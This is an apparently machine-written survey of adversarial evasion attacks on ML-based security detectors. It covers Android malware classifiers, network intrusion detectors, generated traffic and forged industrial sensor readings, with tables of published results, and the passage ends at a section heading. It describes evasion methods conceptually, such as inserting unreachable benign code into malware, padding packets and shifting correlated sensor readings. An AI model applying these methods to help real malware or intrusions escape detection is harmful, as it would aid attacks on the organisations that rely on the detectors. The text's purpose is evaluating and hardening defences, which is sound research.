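DREBIN, a research detector for Android malware, describes an app by a long list of ones and zeros. Each entry records whether the app contains a certain item, such as a permission, a web address or a named component. To turn a 0 into a 1, an attacker who can't edit the list directly must add code to the app that uses the item, along with everything that code needs to work. These additions change other entries too.

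*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives a general account of this gap. In its notation, φ is the procedure that turns an object z, such as an app, into a list of features x, so that φ(z) = x. For programs, φ has no inverse. Different apps can have the same list, and some lists match no app, so an attacker can't work backwards from the list to the code. The procedure also has no gradient, because programs can only change in discrete steps, such as adding or removing an instruction. Images are easier to attack because the gradient can be computed all the way back to the pixels.

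The attacker therefore picks a change δ that would fool the model, edits the app in a way that should produce it, and gets

φ(z′) = x + δ + η.

Here z′ is the edited app, and η stands for the side-effect features, which changed only because the edited app had to meet the practical constraints. Suppose a detector flags every app with a score above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.2. Adding three features typical of harmless apps should lower the score by 1.5, to −0.3. But if the code behind those features also needs a permission that adds 0.5, the score ends up at 0.2 and the detector still flags the app. Side effects can also help the attacker, and for programs it is generally impossible to calculate their exact effect in advance.

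Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack to state four constraints.

| Constraint | What it covers | How the Android attack met it |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes an attacker can make automatically | It only added code and never removed any |
| Preserved semantics | The behaviour that must stay the same | The added code never ran |
| Plausibility | Whether the result looks genuine to a person | Nearly all the added code came from real apps |
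| Robustness to preprocessing | Whether ordinary tools, without machine learning, could undo the change | Standard program analysis did not remove the added code |

The extended version, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), replaces the last constraint with "absent artifacts", meaning the attack leaves no telltale traces. Two of the constraints are hard to verify. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. A person may also have to judge whether the result is plausible.

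Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real attack exists only if some permitted change to the feature list fools the model, because every edited app corresponds to a permitted list. But a list that fools the model is guaranteed to have a matching app only if the attacker can produce every permitted change, which is roughly true of pixels but not of programs. Tests on feature lists can therefore report attacks that nobody could carry out.

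### An attack that produced working apps

DREBIN uses a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each feature present in the app. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of the weights so that a few features can't decide the result. An attacker has to change more features to evade Sec-SVM.

They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, including 17,625 malicious ones. They labeled an app harmless if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal had flagged it and malicious if at least four had, and they discarded those flagged by one to three. They trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the rest. The random split deliberately hid concept drift, so that they could tell whether an app got through because of the attack or because malware had changed. *Adversarial Vulnerability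 Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) notes that most adversarial tests assume fixed data, so researchers know little about how evasion and drift interact.

The attacker in this experiment had full knowledge of the model. The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into the malware and placed them behind conditions that were always false, so they never ran. DREBIN examines apps without running them, so it still counted this code. To keep the result inconspicuous, each copied piece could add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

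The team attacked only malware that the detector had caught. One version of the attack had to bring the app's score just below the threshold, and the other had to bring it well into the range of ordinary harmless apps.

| Detector | Malware caught before the attack | Apps rebuilt, score just below the threshold | Apps rebuilt, score well below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 5,330 of 5,952 (90%) | 89.5% | 85.0% |
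| Sec-SVM | 4,108 of 5,952 (69%) | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Every rebuilt app evaded its detector, so the paper reports a success rate of 100%. That figure leaves out the apps on which the code-copying tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in FlowDroid, the research software they used, rather than to a limit of the attack. An attacker using the same software would still have failed to rebuild between a tenth and a quarter of the apps. Rebuilding an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

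Evading the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, required larger changes, with more than 50 altered features on average out of the 10,000 the team kept. But this took the attacker little extra effort, because one piece of copied code brings many features with it. Most of the altered apps stayed within the range of harmless ones in size and complexity, and those built to evade Sec-SVM were much like those built to evade DREBIN in both respects. Counting altered features had made Sec-SVM seem more robust than it was. It also caught far less malware than DREBIN before any attack, although the team attributes part of its weaker performance to how they trained their version.

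The evidence that the altered malware still worked is good but incomplete. The added code could not run, so the original behaviour should have been unaffected. The team also installed and started the apps on an emulator, which they describe as a smoke test, not a full check of what each app did. The result applies to detectors that examine code without running it. A detector that recorded an app's behaviour would have recorded nothing from the added code.

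*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing problem-space attacks on Android detectors remain largely impractical because copying whole modules from harmless apps introduces many side-effect features and often causes the rebuild to fail. Methods that insert only a few components cause fewer build failures but have limited effect on the detector. Build failures matter less to a criminal with thousands of samples than to one who needs a particular program to get through, so the two papers' figures could be compatible even though their conclusions differ.

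Defences have had mixed results. Cortellazzi and colleagues repeated the attack on 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018, again evaded both detectors, and added tests of adversarial training. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) found that training on altered apps that could really exist, rather than altered feature lists, improved robustness only under some conditions. The benefit depended largely on the type of model and the structure of its features. Another defence uses a model whose malware score can only rise as features are added, so copying in harmless code would not help an attacker evade it. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, an earlier test of this defence on Windows malware cut the detection rate by 13% on average and produced many false positives.

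### The same constraints in network traffic

Network features depend on one another even more directly than app features do. Suppose an attacker sends four 100-byte packets and then one of 600 bytes over two seconds, and the victim's server replies with 2,000 bytes. The detector treats a large maximum packet size as a sign of harmless traffic, so the attacker pads the last packet to 1,000 bytes.

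| Feature | Before padding | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Largest packet sent | 600 bytes | 1,000 bytes |
| Total sent | 1,000 bytes | 1,400 bytes |
| Average packet sent | 200 bytes | 280 bytes |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 200 bytes | 360 bytes |
| Sending rate | 500 bytes per second | 700 bytes per second |
| Total in the server's replies | 2,000 bytes | 2,000 bytes |

The attacker wanted only the change in the top row. If the detector treats a high sending rate as suspicious, the padding could make the flow look more suspicious overall. Stretching the flow to 2.8 seconds would bring the rate back to 500, but it would also change the duration and the pauses between packets. An attack on the feature list doesn't keep these features consistent. It could set the largest packet to 1,000 bytes and leave the total at 1,000, with no bytes left for the other four packets.

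The server controls the size and timing of its replies. An attacker can sometimes influence them, for example by requesting a different page, but can't choose their exact values. If the padded packet carries a password guess, the guess must also reach the login program intact, the packet must not look odd to an analyst who opens it, and the padding must reach the detector without being stripped by a device on the way.

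### The case against attacks on network detectors

elShehaby and Matrawy combine these constraints with the attacker's lack of information. They drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into the conditions it requires, and marked the conditions that an outsider would struggle to meet. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An outsider does not have the model. An organisation that builds its own detector keeps it private, and one that buys a detector sets it up in its own way.
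2. The detector computes its features inside the defender's network, so an outsider can't edit them and has to change the packets.
3. The detector's alerts go to the defender, so an outsider can't learn by trial and error.
4. Even an attacker who trains a surrogate has to guess which features the detector uses and how it scales them.
5. Many features are hard to change. Some are flags that can only be 0 or 1, some describe the victim's replies, and most are tied to others.
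6. Changing the packets may stop the attack from working, and researchers rarely check whether it still does.
7. By the time the attack is ready, the defender may have retrained the model.

The point about editing features is the strongest. Most research on evading network detectors edits the feature list, so that point rules out most published attacks as tested, but not packet-level versions of the same attacks. The complaint that researchers rarely check whether altered traffic still does harm is fair, but the lack of a check doesn't show that the traffic is harmless. Padding or delaying packets would ruin some attacks and leave others, such as password guessing, mostly intact.

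Having to guess which features a detector uses is a real obstacle for attackers, though public datasets and common tools make some guesses better than others. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that guessing could work in some cases. They point to their own earlier defence, which scores each feature by how easily an attacker could change it through real packets and keeps only those that are hard to change. This leaves attackers fewer features to manipulate, whatever their method.

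They also consider an intruder who has taken over enough of the network to read the detector's output. They argue that this intruder could try changes until one worked, without needing gradients. They may be right, but they concede that the intruder could evade the detector and dispute only the method.

### Does retraining stop an attack?

elShehaby and Matrawy tested the last premise on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, after removing outliers. They built three detectors, each with 50 features: an ordinary neural network, a convolutional network (which looks for patterns across neighbouring inputs) and a linear support vector machine. They retrained each one daily on a random sample from all the days so far. An attacker with full access to the model on day n computed the changes and applied them directly to the feature lists. The researchers then measured how well the same attack worked on the models from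 day n and the two following days.

The table gives their results for projected gradient descent. The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy, precision and detection rates they report, which imply equal numbers of attack and harmless flows.

| Model | Measure | Before the attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Detection rate | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
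| | False-positive rate | 0.5% | <0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | Detection rate | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| | False-positive rate | 0.6% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Support vector machine | Detection rate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| | False-positive rate | 0.4% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

One round of retraining restored much of the lost detection. Under the fast gradient sign method, the neural network's detection rate similarly fell to 51.3% and recovered to 88.0% the next day. However, on day n+2 the neural network still missed about one altered attack in seven.

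The accuracy figures, which elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise, make it look as if there was more evasion to undo than there was. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58% on day n, but it still caught 92% of the attacks. Most of its errors were false alerts, because the researchers had also altered the harmless flows in the test set. A real attacker does not control other people's traffic. Flooding analysts with false alerts could be useful to an attacker, but that is a different attack from evasion.

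The support vector machine's perfect recovery is also surprising. For a linear model, the direction of a gradient attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so an old attack should keep working if retraining changes the weights only slightly. Here the weights must have changed a lot. The dataset's creators ran different attacks on different days, so retraining on one day of this data may have changed the model much more than retraining on a day of ordinary traffic from a live network would.

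The experiment gave the attacker full access to the model, which makes the recovery more impressive. But the attacker never adapted to the retraining. An attacker who expected retraining could look for changes that fool several versions of the model, or retrain a surrogate on the same schedule. elShehaby and Matrawy also acknowledge that an update can make a model vulnerable to inputs it used to handle correctly. Three days of data are enough to show that attacks based on an older model's gradients can become less effective, but not how quickly this would happen in a company that retrains monthly.

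### Three routes that remain open

ElShehaby and Matrawy searched the literature from 2022 onwards for evasion methods that change real packets, keep the attack working and need no inside knowledge of the model. Despite their paper's title, they do not claim that evasion is impossible. They consider three routes feasible, though each has a limitation.

One way to evade a detector is to make blind changes. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested this in 2024 by adding between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets from infected machines. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets no feedback, so the method takes little effort but is unreliable. Some changes have no measurable effect, and others make the traffic easier to detect. Retraining probably offers little protection, since the attack doesn't use the model's gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks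 on ML-NIDS* (2026) also considers blind changes the most practical kind of attack, and argues that most defences against gradient attacks place a heavy burden on network defenders for little benefit.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini proposed in 2025 that attackers could also infer the detector's behaviour from side channels, such as response times, processor use and dropped packets. These signals also vary with network load and hardware, so an attacker needs many observations over a long period on the network, which gives the defender more chances to notice the intrusion.

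The attacker's remaining option is to train a surrogate model. Debicha and colleagues did this in 2023 for botnet traffic, changing only its duration, packet count and byte count, which the infected machines could control. Their attacker never queried the real detector. But they assumed the attacker had half of the detector's training data, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider far more than anyone could collect by listening to traffic on a few infected machines.

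That objection is reasonable, and it is strengthened by the fact that detectors perform poorly when moved between networks. A surrogate trained on the wrong traffic may also be a poor guide to the detector it imitates. An attacker who has been inside the target's network for months has better data and so a better chance of evading the detector.

### What attackers have been caught doing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do, whereas the work discussed so far concerns what they could do. The team included researchers from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, a machine-learning security company. Their cases involve spam and phishing (fake pages that steal passwords), not network intrusion.

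The first case describes how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defense. The first three layers check for automated activity, for fake or stolen accounts, and for accounts that behave unlike normal users. The last is a classifier that examines the post's content, the sort of model that most research papers attack. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and Facebook may respond to the same post in different ways, for example by removing it, banning the user or waiting. An attack that fools only the content classifier would be stopped by an earlier layer. Many network detectors are also layered, so traffic that matches a known signature may never reach the model.

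For the second case, the team examined phishing pages that a security company's commercial detector could not classify confidently. The detector is a set of image classifiers that check for features such as company logos and login forms. In July 2022, it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted websites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might have been adversarial examples.

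The attackers' methods were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped images and 16 left out the name. Many pages combined several methods, some of which phishers have used for decades to defeat software that reads text from images. There was no sign that the attackers had used gradients, but Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't rule it out because they can't tell from a page how it was designed.

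The case is strong evidence that simple tricks are common, but the way the team chose its sample makes it weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent. The team looked only at pages that the detector classified with low confidence, which excludes the most successful evasions, those classified as harmless with high confidence. The team also selected candidates by eye, and people may not notice the tiny changes that gradient attacks can make to an image.

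The third case was a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could submit as many versions as they liked and see a score for each, which attackers on a network can rarely do. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages.

| Final place | Queries to the detectors | Day of last submission |
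|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | – |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | – |

The winners used the fewest queries, a common measure of an attack's efficiency, but that measure leaves out human effort. The winning team had two people, who waited to see how others were doing and relied on extensive knowledge of web pages, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier. The fourth team automated its queries, which probably took little human effort. An attacker who pays for labour but can query for free would not necessarily choose the winning method.

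Companies also give these attacks a low priority because of the resources they require. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious pattern. Since plenty of existing attacks already get past detectors, he saw little reason to prioritize adversarial examples.

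The team reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% covered only neural networks and 63% ran tests on images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real systems. Much of what researchers know about evasion therefore comes from work on images, which are the easiest inputs to alter.

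### What a worst-case test is for

The simple tricks that attackers use can still work against commercial detectors. A blurred logo can confuse one, and in 2019 researchers got malware past the commercial product Cylance without computing a gradient. These cases suggest that testers should try simple changes first, such as random padding or a copied logo, because an attacker needs no advanced mathematics to exploit a detector that fails against them.

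Sophisticated attacks also depend less on gradients than the slogan about real attackers implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the best result and repeats. The paper's gradient attack is similar, but uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. This saves effort, but an attacker who can test a malware detector in private may not need the gradient.

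Defenders of white-box tests usually argue that the tests cover future attackers as well as present ones. Security engineers have long assumed that an opponent will learn how a system works, because secrets leak and a defence that relies on them then fails. Costs can also fall quickly, because the expense that the Sophos executive described is mainly that of building a tool, which other people can then use without understanding it. Pierazzi and colleagues built one that produces an evasive app in minutes.

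The theorem on feature lists partly supports this defence. If no permitted change to the list fools a model, no real attack within the same constraints can. But the guarantee covers only the changes the test allows, and a small perturbation budget excludes many real attacks. One earlier study of Android malware limited the attacker to 20 altered features, while the apps that evaded Sec-SVM needed more than 50. With a limit of 20, a tester could have declared Sec-SVM safe from this attack, which takes a couple of minutes.

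Tests on feature lists can therefore be both too harsh, because they count flows that no network could carry, and too lenient, because they leave out large changes that take an attacker almost no effort. For malware detectors that examine code without running it, Pierazzi and colleagues have shown that an attacker who knows the model can create working programs that evade detection. For network detectors, elShehaby and Matrawy have shown that most published attacks assume access an outsider would not have, which is a good reason to doubt alarming success rates. Their finding does not tell a defender how often padding, delays or a well-trained surrogate would succeed. To estimate that, researchers would have to send altered attacks through a real network and check both that the detector missed them and that they still did their damage.

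## Generated traffic and forged sensor readings

Testers can use a generative model to produce thousands of altered attacks without designing each change by hand. The model learns what harmless traffic looks like and reshapes attacks to resemble it. The same approach can forge sensor readings in a waterworks or factory. But a model trained only to fool a detector may produce traffic or readings that could not occur on a real network or machine.

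### A generator trained on the detector's verdicts

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. In *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018), the discriminator instead learns to imitate the detector under attack. Training repeats four steps.

1. The generator takes the record of a real attack plus nine random numbers and returns an altered record.
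2. The detector labels the altered records, along with some harmless ones, as attack or normal.
3. The discriminator learns to reproduce those labels.
4. The generator changes its parameters so that the discriminator gives its records lower attack scores.

The discriminator is therefore a surrogate, and its gradient guides the generator. If D(s) is the discriminator's score for record s, the two networks minimise

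L_D = (average D(s) over records labelled normal) − (average D(s) over records labelled attack)

L_G = average D(G(M, N)),

where G(M, N) is the generator's output for attack record M and random numbers N.

Lin and colleagues used NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a dataset from 1999, which has 41 features in four groups. The first group describes the connection itself, and the second describes its content. The third summarises connections to the same machine or service over the past two seconds, and the fourth does the same over the past 100 connections. For denial-of-service attacks, the team held the first and third groups fixed because they considered these essential to the attack's function, and let the generator change the other two. In a second test, they also fixed 12 features from the second and fourth groups.

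| Detector | Detection rate before | After, attack's function fixed | After, 12 more features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Neural network | 82.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Support vector machine | 82.4% | <0.1% | 25.7% |
| Logistic regression | 79.9% | 1.2% | 34.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.2% | 0.9% | 71.0% |
| Decision tree | 75.1% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Random forest | 73.3% | 1.3% | 26.0% |

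IDSGAN became known for the results in the middle column, but the last column shows how much they depended on which features the generator could change. In the first test, the generator had to keep the failure rate for the past two seconds but could lower the rate for the past 100 connections, which could produce a record of an impossible flood. For example, if a flood makes 300 connections to one machine within two seconds and nearly all of them fail, most of the last 100 must have failed too. The second test fixed both rates.

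The paper also reports near-total success in evading detection for attacks that break into accounts, but the detectors were already catching only 0.6% to 12.7% of these attacks, so there was little detection to evade. Lin and colleagues worked only on feature records and did not generate traffic.

### Generating packets instead of records

In a stronger recent study, *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the packets themselves. Their system, NetMasquerade, uses two models. The first learned the patterns of packet sizes and delays in harmless traffic by filling in hidden values in more than a million flows recorded on an internet backbone. The second decides where to alter an attack. At each step it can change the delay before one packet or insert a dummy packet, and the first model supplies a value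 typical of harmless traffic. The team allowed at most ten steps per flow.

The second model learns by trial and error. Its reward rises with the share of packets that get past the detector and falls with every step. For floods, the reward also depends on the sending rate, so that the model doesn't evade the detector simply by slowing the flood.

NetMasquerade's only feedback is whether its traffic got through. The attack assumes a detector that blocks what it flags, and an outsider may notice the blocking, so elShehaby and Matrawy's objection that alerts go to the defender does not apply. Against one detector, NetMasquerade reached on average 89% of its final success rate after 1,000 probes.

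Liu and colleagues tested six detectors on 12 attacks, including scans, floods, botnets and encrypted web attacks. They also made random changes to the same number of packets, which few studies do. The table gives the average share of altered flows that each detector missed.

| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and extra packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 10.9% | 52.2% | 98.8% |
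| FlowLens | 18.0% | 52.9% | 97.2% |
| NetBeacon | 19.4% | 39.2% | 98.1% |
| Recurrent neural network | 12.6% | 44.9% | 97.8% |
| Neural network on CICFlowMeter features | 22.2% | 50.3% | 96.3% |
| Kitsune | 11.7% | 41.6% | 91.8% |

These figures include any flows the detector would have missed even without changes. The gap between the last two columns is still good evidence that the learned changes matter.

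The evidence that the altered traffic was still an attack is decent but indirect. The system does not change the contents or sizes of the original packets, and the team sent the altered traffic as real packets. For the two floods, they compared the bandwidth before and after the changes and found almost no difference (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 and 0.013, where 0 means identical distributions). Bandwidth is the right thing to measure because a flood does its harm through volume. For the other attacks, they relied on the argument that packets with the same contents do the same harm. That is plausible for a web attack, but they worked from recordings, so they could not confirm it on a live target.

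### A tank that has to add up

In an industrial control system, sensors measure quantities such as water levels, and small computers called controllers use the readings to switch pumps and valves. A detector monitors the same data for signs of an attack, so an intruder who is damaging the process may forge sensor readings to hide the damage. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes earlier work that used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to forge readings against a detector based on a recurrent neural network.

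Physical quantities constrain one another. The level in a tank follows

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / base area.

In a simple example, a tank has a base of 10 m². While the inlet pump runs, 2 m³ of water flows in and 1 m³ flows out each minute, so the level rises by 0.1 m a minute. The controller should stop the pump at 2.2 m. An intruder who wants the tank to overflow freezes the level reading at 2.0 m, so the pump keeps running. The table shows the readings five minutes later.

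| Reading | Truth | Level forged | Level and inflow forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet pump | On | On | On |
| Inflow per minute | 2 m³ | 2 m³ | 1 m³ |
| Outflow per minute | 1 m³ | 1 m³ | 1 m³ |
| Level | 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Contradiction | None | The level should have risen by 0.5 m | A running pump should deliver 2 m³ |

Each forgery that removes one contradiction creates another. Raising the outflow reading instead would balance this tank, but the extra water would then be missing from the next one. An intruder who starts late and moves the level reading from 2.5 m to 2.0 m in one second also creates a contradiction, because the tank would take five minutes to drain that much.

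The forged reading also has to keep the attack going. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) considers an attacker whose false readings reach both the controller and the detector. In the tank, a forged level above 2.2 m would make the controller stop the pump, which would end the attack even if the detector raised no alarm.

### FEVA-ICS

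*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around these constraints. The attacker can alter sensor readings but not the recorded state of pumps and valves, and can see whether the detector raises an alert but not how it works. The attacker looks for the smallest change that reverses the detector's result, subject to three rules. Every reading must stay within its sensor's valid range. The change must not jump from one moment to the next. Many detectors examine overlapping stretches of time, so a reading that appears in several stretches must have the same forged value in all of them.

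The benchmark's own attack, CorrShift, takes a short batch of consecutive readings and shifts each sensor's readings by a constant equal to 1% of that sensor's range. It shifts the readings of sensors that normally rise together in the same direction, and those of sensors that normally move oppositely in opposite directions. The attack tries several such combinations on the detector and keeps the one that causes the most errors.

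Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that correlation is only a rough substitute for physics. In the tank, CorrShift might raise both the inflow and the level readings. A higher inflow should make the level rise faster, but adding a constant to the level readings doesn't change how fast they rise. The two sets of readings are then slightly inconsistent, though at 1% the mismatch may be too small to notice.

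The team used two public datasets. SWaT comes from a real water-treatment testbed and has 449,920 readings of 51 sensors and actuators, about 12% of them recorded during attacks. BATADAL simulates a water-distribution network and has 4,178 readings of 44 features, about 10% of them from attacks. The 14 detectors ranged from decision trees to recurrent autoencoders. The table shows CorrShift's effect on seven of the SWaT detectors. The false-positive rates are derived from the accuracy, precision and detection rates in the paper.

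| Detector | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.8% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 0% | <1% | 100% |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 80.1% | <0.1% | 8% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 85.0% | 0% | 16% | 43% |
| One-class support vector machine | 68.9% | 0% | <1% | 86% |
| Support vector machine | 85.1% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
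| Neural network with smoothing filter | 85.4% | 98.5% | <1% | 37% |

Ten of the 14 detectors missed all or nearly all of the attacks. Ghosh and colleagues say that only the support vector machine and the network with a smoothing filter kept some robustness. The support vector machine did so only because it flagged every reading, which makes it useless. The filtered network did better, but it raised false alerts on more than a third of harmless readings, which an operator would not tolerate.

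The false positives appear because the attack also altered harmless data, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining experiment, but here the aim was to wear operators out. The detection rate shows how well the attack evades the detector.

For several detectors, a shift of about 1% made every verdict wrong. A result this extreme needs a comparison with random shifts of the same size, which the paper lacks. If random shifts did nearly as much damage, these detectors would be unable to cope with a slightly miscalibrated sensor. That would be just as worrying, but we would learn little about CorrShift from it.

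The attack also has an advantage over a real intruder because it can try many versions of the same batch. In a running plant, those moments would have passed before the second try. An intruder would need a private copy of the detector or a lot of time.

#### CorrShift and the surrogate attacks

The benchmark also includes two attacks run on surrogate neural networks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. CorrShift weakened most detectors more than these attacks did. On the random forest, the surrogate attacks left the detection rate at about 71%, while CorrShift reduced it to zero.

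The comparison set different limits on altering attack readings. The surrogate methods had a budget of 0.001 on normalised data, while CorrShift's setting was 0.01 of each sensor's range. The team tried a larger budget for the surrogate methods in one case. With a budget of 0.1, the random forest still caught between 71% and 79% of the attacks, even though the surrogate had agreed with it on 98.3% of ordinary readings. Close agreement on ordinary data therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer.

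Ghosh and colleagues also took the altered readings made against one detector and gave them to another.

| Made against | Tested on | Gradient attack | CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | Random forest | 51.4% | 90.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | 66.8% | 73.7% |
| Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| Decision tree | Convolutional network | 12.1% | 12.1% |

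They conclude from the last row that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently. However, both methods scored exactly 12.14%, which matches the share of attack readings in SWaT. A convolutional network would produce that score if it called every reading normal, so it may have missed every attack.

Ghosh and colleagues note that results on two water datasets may not carry over to other plants. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) adds that the usual "normal" and "attack" labels can hide how differently the attacks in such datasets behave.

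### Four checks on a generated test

A test with generated inputs means little unless the tester checks that the traffic is valid, any physical readings are plausible, the attack still works, and random changes would not have been as effective. Skipping any of these checks can make a detector look worse or better than it is.

Validity is the easiest property to check. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes altered inputs that evaded a detector while they existed only as numbers in memory. When the researchers saved them as packet files and read them back, the detector's scores returned nearly to their original values, which marked the traffic as malicious. A test that used only the numbers in memory would have recorded a failure that no real traffic could cause. Invalid inputs can also make a defence look better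 than it is. One of the paper's two methods for spotting altered traffic works on the re-read files, so it was tested against a weakened version of the attack.

Some researchers check the feature list against rules instead. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi forbid negative values, preserve known relations between features and keep values within plausible ranges. On CIC-IDS2017, their random forest stayed stable under every attack, while a neural network did much worse under projected gradient descent. Such rules remove obviously invalid lists, but a list can satisfy them all even if no sequence of packets could produce it.

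Physical plausibility works the same way. A learned detector might miss the frozen tank level, although a one-line rule comparing flow with level would catch it. The detector has failed, but the plant may still be safe if it uses the rule. Flagging a half-metre drop in one second is weak evidence that a detector would catch a careful intruder, who would avoid such a jump.

*NetGuise* (2026) disguises traffic to get it past classifiers such as those that censors use. All 411 packets in one of its test flows were sent successfully, and 80.1% of the evasion attempts succeeded after replay on a network testbed. This is good evidence that the disguised traffic is valid, but it doesn't show that a disguised attack would still work, because the traffic wasn't meant to cause harm.

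Amoeba, another method designed against censorship, shows how evasion rates can mislead when testers don't check whether the altered traffic would still work in an attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it got 96.3% of attack flows past Whisper, almost as many as NetMasquerade. But Amoeba splits and pads packets, and the receiving computer has to put them back together. Someone evading a censor can arrange this with the receiver, but an attacker can't expect a victim to cooperate. In some cases, Amoeba also produced packets of illegal sizes.

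An attack that loses only part of its effect is harder to judge. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates traffic packet by packet and reports an average evasion rate of 92.78%. It lists what each attack needs to work, such as a high sending rate for password guessing, and penalises the generator for departing from the original rate. Yet the password-guessing flows that evaded detection still differed from the original rate by 40% to 76% on average, depending on the detector. If the difference was a slowdown, the attack would still guess passwords, but fewer per minute. That could count as evasion or as a partial success for the defender, depending on how long the attacker can wait.

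An attack that has lost its effect can also make a detector look better than it is. If the altered tank reading stops the pump, there is no longer an attack to detect, but the tester still counts an alert as a detection.

Comparing a generator with random changes shows how much of a result is due to the generator. Against FlowLens, NetMasquerade got 95.4% of the Mirai botnet's flows through, while random delays and extra packets got 93.7% through. The detector failed in both cases, so the attacker hardly needed a generator. The comparison can also expose a weak test. An older generator, Traffic Manipulator, got only 27.0% of attacks past the recurrent network, while random changes got 44.9% past it. A tester who had used only Traffic Manipulator would have thought the network much safer than it was.

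### Training on generated attacks

Adversarial training can also use generated attacks. It would be most useful if it helped against generators the defender had never seen, but none of these studies trains a detector on one generator's attacks and tests it on another's.

FEVA-ICS comes closest, with adversarially trained versions of two of its detectors. The paper does not say which altered readings went into the training.

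| Detector | Training | Accuracy before CorrShift | Accuracy after | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (SWaT) | Ordinary | 84.4% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes (SWaT) | Adversarial | 84.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | Ordinary | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | Adversarial | 67.1% | 26.3% | 37.1% |

Adversarial training helped the decision tree somewhat and made naive Bayes worse. Under attack, even the improved tree wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the harmless readings, so neither result would persuade an operator to rely on the method.

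Liu and colleagues argue that training on altered feature lists would not stop NetMasquerade, because inserting a few packets can move a flow a long way in feature space. They tested a related defence that guarantees correct verdicts within a small region of that space. NetMasquerade still succeeded at a high rate on all eight datasets, and on some it did better than it had without the defence, probably because the defence adds noise that makes the detector less accurate. They suggest training on altered packets instead, or varying the model at random so that an attacker has no fixed target, but they leave both to future work.

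## A 2026 experiment on altered attacks and unseen attacks

A detector that withstands altered attacks may still miss a kind of attack that was absent from its training data. Researchers can produce thousands of altered attacks, but labelled examples of new attacks are scarce by definition, so some researchers use altered or generated attacks as stand-ins for new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, by Abdulhamid Zaro of Hebron University, tests whether this substitution works.

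Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, and left whole types of attack out of training only to check that altered attacks behaved like new ones. They behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the paper.

### Two tests of the same detectors

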